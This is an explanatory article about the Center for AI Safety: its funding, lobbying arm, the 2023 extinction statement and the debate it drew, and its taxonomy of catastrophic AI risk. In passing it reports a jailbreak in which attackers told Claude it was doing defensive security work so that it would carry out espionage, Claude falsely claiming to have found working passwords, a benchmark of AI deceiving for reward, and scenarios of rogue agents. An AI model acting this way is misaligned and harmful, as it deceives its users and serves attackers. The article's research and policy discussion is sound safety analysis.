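# The Center for AI Safety: its four sources of catastrophic AI risk and the policies it has asked for

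## What the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund are

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a non-profit in San Francisco that studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale and how people might prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who is its executive and research director, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. Since July 2023 it has had a sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for legislation in Washington and the states.

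In 2023 CAIS researchers sorted the possible causes of an AI catastrophe into four sources: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Each source covers a family of threat models. A threat model, a term from computer security, is an explicit account of who or what might do harm, by what route and to what target. People who argue about an AI policy often have different threat models in mind without noticing. For example, a rule that keeps a dangerous system away from terrorists doesn't help if the danger is an accident at the company that built it.

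### Research and field-building

The Center for AI Safety says on its *About us* page that its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence" and that its work falls into research, field-building and advocacy.

Much of the research produces benchmarks, which are standard tests that score AI systems on some property. MACHIAVELLI (2023) is a set of text-based games in which an AI player can often score more points by deceiving or hurting other characters, so researchers can measure how much a system will misbehave for reward. Other papers offer methods. *Representation Engineering* (2023) looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and uses them to monitor or steer the model. The newest paper featured in CAIS's *Work overview*, *AI Wellbeing* (April 2026), is much further from the center's policy work. Richard Ren,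 Kunyang Li, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues report that language models consistently behave as though some experiences were good for them and others bad, and that several independent measures of this agree more closely as models get larger. They leave open whether the models are conscious.

CAIS does not pursue research that makes AI safer by making it more capable in general, as it explains in *Research Projects*. A more capable model also makes fewer mistakes, so without this rule a research group could present almost any advance in AI as an advance in safety. The boundary is not sharp, though, and CAIS decides for itself which projects the rule excludes.

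Field-building means getting more people to do safety research and giving them what they need. They mostly lack compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI systems. Researchers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Experiments on large models need expensive chips that few university groups can buy, so CAIS runs a cluster of them that safety researchers can use for free. About 20 research laboratories use it. CAIS also offers an introductory course, a textbook called *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a three-month fellowship on the social effects of advanced AI, and SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with $250,000 in prizes.

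For general readers, CAIS publishes the essay magazine AI Frontiers and the AI Safety Newsletter, which assumes no technical background. The newsletter's 86th issue, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, came out after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026.

CAIS is a fairly small organization. It had five employees in December 2022, according to Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, a profile drawn from tax filings, and more than a dozen by the time of TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks*. CAIS's own undated tally lists 170 safety papers across its programmes, 100 researchers using the cluster, 300 students trained in technical safety, and over 500 machine-learning researchers at its events. These counts of activity give little idea of how much the work reduced the risks.

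Most of CAIS's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Both are prominent in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In 2023 VentureBeat reported that CAIS received over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, the couple's grantmaking organization. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants to CAIS from nine grantmakers in 2023 and 2024, of which about $9.2 million (roughly 70%) came from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave another $2.5 million and Georgetown University $361,000. The non-profit parent of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave $333,333 in 2024. That is under 3% of the total, too little to call CAIS dependent on an AI company, but it comes from the industry that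 CAIS wants the government to regulate.

### Why there are two organizations

CAIS and the Action Fund are separate because of American tax law. CAIS is a 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities, as the Center for AI Safety (2025) states in its terms of use. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and in return the charity must stay out of election campaigns and may lobby only within limits.

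Lobbying here means only trying to influence specific legislation, either by approaching lawmakers or by urging the public to do so. A charity may publish research, brief officials on a technical question or warn the world about a danger without lobbying. CAIS itself could therefore organize the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and lead the statement against Anthropic in November 2026. Drafting a bill and asking senators to vote for it does count as lobbying.

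By default, a charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, which the law defines only vaguely. It can instead choose a numerical limit, which is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes in a year plus smaller shares of further spending, falling to 5% of everything above $1.5 million, up to a maximum of $1 million in total. CAIS's recorded grants in 2023 and 2024 average $6.5 million a year. A charity that spent that much could spend about $475,000 a year on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of this going to appeals to the public.

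The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), the category for social welfare organizations. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its stated purpose, and may take part in elections so long as this is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, an online database entry, puts its lobbying spending at $490,000 in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025. CAIS could perhaps have done most of this lobbying within the legal limit for a charity, though the comparison is rough because tax law and lobbying disclosures count slightly different things. But it would have had no room to expand its lobbying, and a mistake could have cost it money or even led to the loss of its charitable status. Many American advocacy groups pair a charity with a lobbying body for the same reason.

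### The Action Fund

The Action Fund began small. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, which draws on the fund's 2023 tax return, lists revenue of $718,870, all from contributions, and expenses of $139,139 for the half-year after the fund was formed in July. The fund had two employees. More than half of its spending went to pay Varun Krovi, then its director, while Hendrycks served as president without pay. In September 2023 it registered to lobby the federal government on its own behalf, using its own staff.

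Krovi is now executive director of the CAIS Action Fund and the only person listed on its *Action Fund Team* page. He was previously a chief of staff in Congress. The Action Fund credits him with a key role in both the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for organizations.

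In 2023, the Action Fund described its purpose as promoting policies that reduce "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", a phrase CAIS also uses. It now describes itself as a nonpartisan organization that works to keep the United States ahead in AI and to guard the country against "AI-related national security threats". Its four priorities are American leadership in making AI chips, compute security, the prevention of malicious use, and American leadership of international cooperation on safe AI.

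This wording is in slight tension with the four sources of risk. If competition between states could lead to catastrophe, then an organization that works to keep one state ahead is to some extent taking part in that competition. One reply is that a country with a secure lead has less reason to cut corners. Another is that members of Congress will act on a national security argument when they would ignore one about extinction. Both replies seem somewhat plausible, but only the first addresses whether the policy would work, since the second is about how to present it.

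The compute security priority concerns the most advanced AI chips, which are subject to export controls, legal restrictions on sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. An exporter usually needs a government licence for a controlled item, and the government can refuse it for some buyers or whole countries. A licence covers a particular destination, but chips are small and easy to resell, so part of the problem is finding out where they go afterwards.

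Much of the Action Fund's work in Washington is getting provisions into other people's bills. In 2024, it sent congressional offices 15 proposals for adding AI safety measures to defence and general funding bills, according to Longterm Wiki. These bills are attractive because Congress has to pass them in some form nearly every year, whereas a separate bill on AI can fail to get out of committee.

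Its best-known campaign was in California, where it co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so the systems that qualify change each year. In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. In California, that legislator is called the author, and a sponsor is usually an outside organization that proposes the bill, often helps draft it, and then gathers support and testifies for it. SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a state senator, and its sponsors were the Action Fund, Encode Justice (a youth organization concerned with AI) and Economic Security California Action. In the Fortune article *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, Goldman (2024) wrote that Wiener had "sponsored" the bill, using the word in its ordinary sense, and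 reported that Hendrycks had played a big role in drafting it.

### Hendrycks's ties to AI companies

Hendrycks's part in the drafting is one reason people have looked closely at his other positions. In 2021, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he predicted on an online forum that Elon Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. Musk started an AI company, xAI, in July 2023 and took on Hendrycks as its safety adviser. In November 2024 Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models, and which investors then valued at about $14 billion. He told Fortune that he had no equity in Scale or the other companies he advised, and that Scale paid him $12 a year and xAI $1.

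The sharpest criticism concerned Hendrycks's investment in Gray Swan AI, a smaller company that develops tools for auditing the risks of AI models. He was an investor during the negotiations over SB 1047, and critics pointed out that the bill would have required the companies it covered to use such tools. They said he had helped write a bill that would create customers for a business he partly owned. Hendrycks answered in a post on X that he would sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, as Goldman reported.

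This seems a reasonable answer to the worry about profit, at least from then on. But Hendrycks held the stake while he was working on SB 1047, and the critics were right that he stood to gain. It is harder to say whether the stake influenced what he asked for. He had worked on AI safety for years before the bill, and someone with his views would probably have wanted outside checks on frontier models anyway.

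An adviser with a token salary and no shares can still have a conflict of interest, because he can gain access and allies and become reluctant to criticize people he works with. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI when Hendrycks joined, became one of his co-authors on the 2025 proposal for deterrence between states. xAI competes directly with Anthropic, the company that CAIS singled out in November 2026. Hendrycks was still at xAI in April 2025, on the same $1 salary and without equity, according to SCAI's *Dan HENDRYCKS* (2025), a contributor's biography for a conference in Singapore. According to second-hand accounts, he said in November 2026 that he no longer advises any AI company. If that is right, the head of CAIS was not advising a rival of Anthropic when CAIS made its statement against the company, but he had done so for at least most of two years.

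## The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction

On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it by that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### How CAIS gathered the signatures

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI had been a taboo topic, and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. CAIS wrote and hosted the statement. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that the text went first to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and then to the major AI companies, where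 some employees signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He and Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and CAIS pointed out in its press release that none of Meta's leaders had. But Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the heads of three of the leading AI companies, all signed.

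The other signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India. They included the chief technology officer of Microsoft, a member of the US Congress, a former president of Estonia and academics who study pandemics and nuclear weapons. Dustin Moskovitz, the source of most of CAIS's money, signed too.

In a preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A researcher who is worried but believes hardly anyone else is will probably keep quiet, and her silence helps convince her colleagues that they are alone too. A public list of names breaks this pattern even if it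 changes nobody's mind about AI. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. In a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, CAIS said it hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme.

### What the sentence leaves out

The sentence states a priority but no cause or remedy. People could sign it whether they feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus or that companies would lose control of their own systems. CAIS did not sort these causes into its four sources until three weeks later. The signatories' views on remedies differed at least as much as their views on causes. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most outspoken critics of AI development, alongside the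 chief executives of companies developing AI.

Hendrycks deliberately kept the statement short. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports that he also said people might object to small details in a longer text.

The sentence also gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it, since even a small chance of losing everyone might deserve a serious effort, and so could someone who puts it at one in two. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts thought the risk worth taking seriously, but little evidence of how large they thought it was. CAIS blurred this distinction by giving its press release the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with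 Nuclear War", when the signatories had agreed only that the two risks belong in the same class of priorities.

### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

In March 2023, two months before CAIS published its one-sentence statement, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI, published a more demanding open letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* then made seven recommendations to governments, including mandatory outside audits, controls on access to compute, national AI agencies and liability for harm.

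Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, but few people from the leading AI laboratories did. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The CAIS sentence had no technical nuance either, as Meyer remarked, but it did not call for a pause, and Altman signed it, though Musk and Wozniak did not. Laboratories could agree to it without changing anything they were doing, which seems to be a large part of why their leaders signed.

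In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, with a preamble that closely follows CAIS's wording about common knowledge. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The first ten signatories listed included a former national security adviser and the political strategist Steve Bannon, but no head of an AI company.

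In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi places the 2025 text between the earlier two because it is more prescriptive than the CAIS sentence but does not restrict ordinary AI development. He signed both short statements and thinks the pause letter damaged the CAIS statement, because opponents could then treat anyone who warned about extinction as someone who had wanted to stop AI in 2023.

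He also records an objection from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that applies to the 2025 text but hardly at all to CAIS's. Ball argued that nobody would enjoy signing the prohibition once it was spelled out, because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. He also did not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone shows the technology to be safe. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a child labour law is far easier to carry out. He is right, but that isn't a reason to keep quiet about the goal. The CAIS sentence avoids this dispute because it proposes no rule, but a government that agrees with it must therefore look elsewhere for policies.

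### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

Most readers will take the two examples, pandemics and nuclear war, as a hint about how to respond to AI. Governments deal with pandemics through disease surveillance, national health agencies and the World Health Organization. They deal with nuclear weapons through treaties between rivals and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into bombs. If extinction from AI belongs in the same class, company policies and voluntary promises seem like weak protection.

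Hendrycks said in the press release that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to "set up institutions" so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. He also said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that AI needed "the same level of effort". A week before CAIS published the statement, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI had proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

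David Moschella disputes the comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argues that AI is a valuable tool people want to use, unlike a virus, which they want to contain or eradicate. He also thinks the pandemic weakens the case for powerful institutions, since the World Health Organization gave in to political pressure and the American health authorities lost public trust. On nuclear war, he argues that AI is not primarily a military technology, and that war has been prevented by mutually assured destruction, the knowledge that an attacker would be destroyed in return. He sees no equivalent in business, where he says most of the changes from AI will happen.

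Moschella would have compared AI to climate change instead. Fossil fuels, like AI, are useful and in use everywhere, and their harm builds up over time, so warnings, scientific panels and summits can bring about gradual change. This comparison fits job losses or the slow spread of false information quite well, but it fits an engineered pandemic badly, because a single release could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Climate change is also an odd model for how to solve a problem. Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners and a signatory of the CAIS statement, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

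Moschella is more convincing when he says that preventing the spread of AI would not work like preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another for almost nothing. The closest equivalent to uranium is AI hardware. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the supply chain for advanced AI chips is extremely concentrated, which would let governments control who can build the most powerful systems. His argument supports nuclear-style controls on chips and large computing centres, but those controls would do little about models already in circulation.

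The dispute over analogies stems from a disagreement about how soon machines might surpass human intelligence in general. Moschella thought this was a very long way off, if it ever came, so governments could wait and learn which parts of AI needed rules. That position was much easier to hold in June 2023 than it is now.

### Present harms and the first CAIS policy list

The most common objection in 2023 was that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made it in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, citing biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what corporations do in the name of AI and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer system in the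 *Terminator* films.

Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and that "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He added that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them. This is true in principle, but legislators' time and newspapers' space are limited, so a critic could agree with him and still object to which risks get the most attention.

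CAIS gave a more concrete answer on 5 June, six days after the statement, in a one-page document. It seems to be the earliest list of policies that CAIS endorsed as an organization, though its newsletter had discussed other people's proposals before. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* contains three requests, all of which CAIS took from existing proposals:

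- Developers should be legally liable for harm caused by their AI systems, and should not be able to pass all responsibility to their customers with a standard disclaimer. CAIS argued that this would help the victims of misinformation and biased algorithms now, and would give companies a reason to put safety first later.
- Regulators should scrutinize general-purpose AI throughout the product cycle, including the choice of training data, instead of only looking at finished applications. In the short term this could reduce bias and the unpaid use of copyrighted work. In the long term CAIS hoped it would help prevent goal misspecification, where developers train a system towards something slightly different from what they want. It also hoped that closer oversight of data would slow down research on more capable AI.
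- Humans should be able to step in and override the decisions of high-risk automated systems, as the European Union's draft AI Act proposed. The same power that lets an official reverse a biased decision could let an operator shut down a dangerous system.

The first two came from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. According to the institute's announcement of the brief, two of the people who led the work on it, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru, were from DAIR. So within a week of the statement, CAIS was endorsing proposals that two of Baker's colleagues had helped draft, which is better evidence for "yes/and" than what Hendrycks told reporters.

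The two camps still differed over what should come first. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation* argued that enforcing existing laws and dealing with today's problems is the "critical groundwork" for handling any later risk, since a society that cannot regulate present systems will not manage future ones. CAIS could accept almost all of this. The disagreement appears in measures that address only one side's concerns, such as auditing recruitment software for bias, which does very little to stop an AI system from escaping control, or keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists, which does nothing for a job applicant whom biased software has turned down. CAIS's list includes only measures that address both sides' concerns, and it doesn't specify a regulator, penalties or which systems it covers.

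### Self-promotion and regulatory capture

Baker also called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which can impress investors. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were essentially saying "hold me back!" and called this a form of bluffing. Meyer thought the lack of detail appealed strongly to the executives because they could promote their technology without limiting their own options.

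Hendrycks replied that the fear was real and older than the publicity, because many people in the industry had expressed it privately for some time. The charge fits some signatories much better than others. Hinton had just given up a job at Google, and McKibben had no AI model to sell. The charge is harder to rule out for the executives, who gave up nothing by signing and kept building AI. But a person who sincerely believed that the technology was dangerous, and that rivals would build it anyway, might behave the same way. Their conduct in 2023 therefore does not settle what they believed, and the statement could be true even if their motives were bad.

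A more specific worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Altman had supported a government licence for makers of the most advanced models, which a rich company could obtain more easily than a new one, and TechSpot reported the suspicion that he was calling for regulation to stifle rivals. He had also threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the draft AI Act before partly retracting the threat, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted. The critics would predict this pattern of supporting regulation in general but resisting an actual law.

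CAIS does not seem to have answered the charge of regulatory capture directly. Its nearest reply is the request in its June document for liability that would fall on the original developers. The AI Now brief, in a passage CAIS quoted, describes these developers as "often well resourced large companies" and objects to rules that leave all the responsibility with smaller firms further down the chain. A company trying to write rules in its own favour would be unlikely to start by asking for this liability. But CAIS had asked the executives to sign only the one-sentence statement, so they never had to say what they thought of the policies in the June document.

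### What governments did with it

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". When a reporter asked about it at the White House, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that the country had to mitigate the risks of AI to seize its opportunities. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. These responses show that the statement made extinction a subject that a head of government could discuss in public, which was one of CAIS's aims.

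A week after the statement, CAIS suggested in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* that it had had a larger effect. The newsletter recalled that Jean-Pierre had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, and contrasted this with a new federal research plan that called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. It also mentioned a meeting at which Sunak pressed AI companies to put guardrails in place. But the White House published the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, and Sunak's meeting was on 24 May, so both are signs that governments were already acting on AI risk.

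Later in 2023, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and both Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. It is similarly hard to credit the statement with these steps, because ChatGPT's release, the pause letter, Altman's Senate testimony and the statement all came within about six months and pushed in the same direction. The statement may well have helped by making the worry look respectable, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other events.

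None of this produced oversight of AI on the scale of that for pandemics and nuclear war, the statement's two examples. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the statement among researchers' warnings that AI faces less oversight than other high-risk sectors and that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026), Krueger went further than his own 2023 wording and put the danger above other risks rather than alongside them.

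## The four sources of risk, part one: malicious use and AI races

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 did not explain what could cause an AI catastrophe. CAIS did so three weeks later in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which sorts the dangers into four sources and suggests remedies for each. The three researchers wrote it for a wide audience, with pictures and invented stories that their technical papers don't have.

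"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use is intentional. The paper calls an AI race an environmental or structural cause, because competition pushes companies and states into choices that are in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidental. Rogue AIs are an internal cause, because the trouble comes from the AI system itself.

Sorting risks by cause separates dangers that have similar outcomes but need different remedies. A terrorist could start an engineered pandemic, but so could a military that automates its bioweapons research to keep up with an enemy and accepts some chance of a leak. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a Soviet military laboratory that accidentally released anthrax in 1979, killing at least 66 people, though no terrorist or strong competitive pressure was involved.

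For each source, the paper gives a list of hazards, at least one story of how things could go wrong, some suggestions and a sketch of a world that has dealt with the problem. Some of the catastrophes are existential, meaning that humanity could never recover from them, as with extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly don't estimate how likely their scenarios are, and they admit that some are incompatible with one another. This is a reasonable way to write a checklist, but it gives a government little help in deciding what to spend money on. Their one clear judgment about likelihood is that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that people failed to agree to end the races.

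### Malicious use: bioterrorism

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 in a 1995 poison gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult wanted to end the world, and a contagious virus would have suited that purpose much better than gas.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create a new pathogen. The paper treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to this number, because one person is enough to start one. If AI assistants gave the same skills to orders of magnitude more people, the risk would grow in proportion. Defenders would also have little time to respond. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection.

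"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. These were only computer designs, and someone would still have had to make the chemicals. The whole argument depends on how much AI can help with making them, and in 2023 there was hardly any evidence on that question.

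*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that filter out dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

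AI made no measurable difference to the main outcome, completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But the models often got DNA sequences wrong, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

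These numbers are hard to reconcile with an increase of orders of magnitude, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025, but they aren't very reassuring. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are now more than a year old. Beginners are also the people least able to notice when an AI gives them a wrong sequence. The trial didn't test anyone like the attackers in Hendrycks and colleagues' story, an extremist group that has been trying to make a virus for years.

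The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants already had a laboratory and materials, the DNA task was simplified, and nobody had to combine the separate steps into one project. So the 6.6% who succeeded with only the internet might not have been able to make a virus at home.

### Malicious use: released agents and persuasion

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal by itself instead of only answering questions. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that people will deliberately release agents with dangerous goals. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, somebody built ChaosGPT, an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. It wasn't capable enough to do any harm, but a better model with the same instructions might be.

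"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" lists several motives for releasing a dangerous AI agent. Some people would want revenge for losing their jobs to automation, and others might come to believe that their chatbot deserves its freedom. A few prominent AI researchers have written that machines should succeed humans. Richard Sutton, for example, has argued that we should not resist being displaced. Writing this is very different from releasing a dangerous agent, and the paper gives no example of anyone acting on such a view. But as with pathogens, one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

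The clearest recent case of people using agents for harm had a more ordinary motive, espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 companies and government bodies. The attackers broke the job into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive security work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each campaign. The group broke into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

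This attack was intentional, so it counts as malicious use under the paper's principle. But Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberattacks mainly under the military race, since states carry out the most serious ones. The overlap matters because access controls may delay a state but are unlikely to stop it. A state has money and patience that a lone criminal lacks, and it can eventually build its own model.

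Propaganda is another hazard on their list. AI systems can continuously write different messages for every reader, and people who treat a chatbot as a friend may trust whatever it tells them. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that if everyone has such systems, people will encounter so many falsehoods that they stop believing anything. They also see a danger in only a government or a company having them, because it could then decide what people hear.

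The part about persuasive power has held up well. In a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are the more impressive result, since people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up. But a propagandist also has to get people to listen, often while opponents are using AI to argue the other side. So it remains unclear whether persuasive AI would break down a society's shared sense of what is true, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

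### Restricting access and concentrating power

The most direct remedy for malicious use is to keep dangerous AI systems away from dangerous people. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies offer such systems only through their own cloud services and check who their customers are. They want developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before releasing it for anyone to download. They also mention restricting who gets compute through export controls and limits built into the hardware.

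The espionage case shows both a weakness and a benefit of this approach. Claude was available only through services with safeguards, and the attackers got past them with their prompts. But Anthropic could monitor the service they used, so it noticed the attack and banned the accounts. If the attackers had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, no company could have done either.

Restricting access, however, leaves fewer people in control of the most powerful systems, and those people may misuse them. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a separate hazard. Frightened governments might keep AI for a trusted minority and watch everyone else closely, which could lead to a dictatorship that is very hard to remove. Rulers have always needed many people to spy on the population and enforce their orders, and some of those people could refuse. AI could replace them. It could also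 make a dictatorship last longer, since many have fallen when the dictator died and AI systems don't die. Companies could use the same power to manipulate their customers and outweigh voters' influence on politics.

Powerful AI systems might also entrench moral mistakes. If people had built such systems in the 1960s and given them the values of the time, we might still be stuck with those values. Future generations will probably think some of our views are terrible too.

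Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that society must strike a balance. Ideally, the most dangerous systems would not exist, or a democratically accountable body would control them under strong checks, using no more surveillance than necessary. This describes the aim well, but almost none of their suggestions would achieve it. Cloud access, customer checks and export controls all shift power to companies and governments, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain who would stop a government from misusing a system that only it may use. Restricting only a few capabilities, such as advanced biology, could leave most people with most of the benefits. That works fairly well for specialized models but less well for general-purpose ones, where the same abilities help with medicine, weapons, persuasion and surveillance.

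Some of their other remedies mostly avoid this problem because they don't require anyone to decide who may use AI. These include testing wastewater for new pathogens, installing ultraviolet lamps that make indoor air safer, and producing better protective equipment. Such measures would help against any pandemic, whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory or an animal. They are perhaps the least controversial suggestions in the paper, though they wouldn't help against propaganda or cyberattacks.

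Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to be legally liable for the harm their systems cause, as CAIS had requested earlier that month. They give the example of strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage even if nobody can prove it was careless. The company would then have to buy insurance, and its prices would reflect the risk. This seems likely to work for moderate harms. But a pandemic that killed millions would bankrupt any company before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit can't be a strong enough incentive in the worst cases.

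### Military and corporate races

An AI race can lead to a catastrophe that nobody in it wants. Hendrycks and colleagues give a military example. Suppose generals think that giving AI more control over weapons carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If they regard defeat as the end of their nation, they may accept a 10% chance of human extinction. The enemy's generals reason in the same way. If both sides take the risk and the two risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control of its AI, and neither has gained an advantage. The percentages are made up, but the nuclear arms race had a similar structure.

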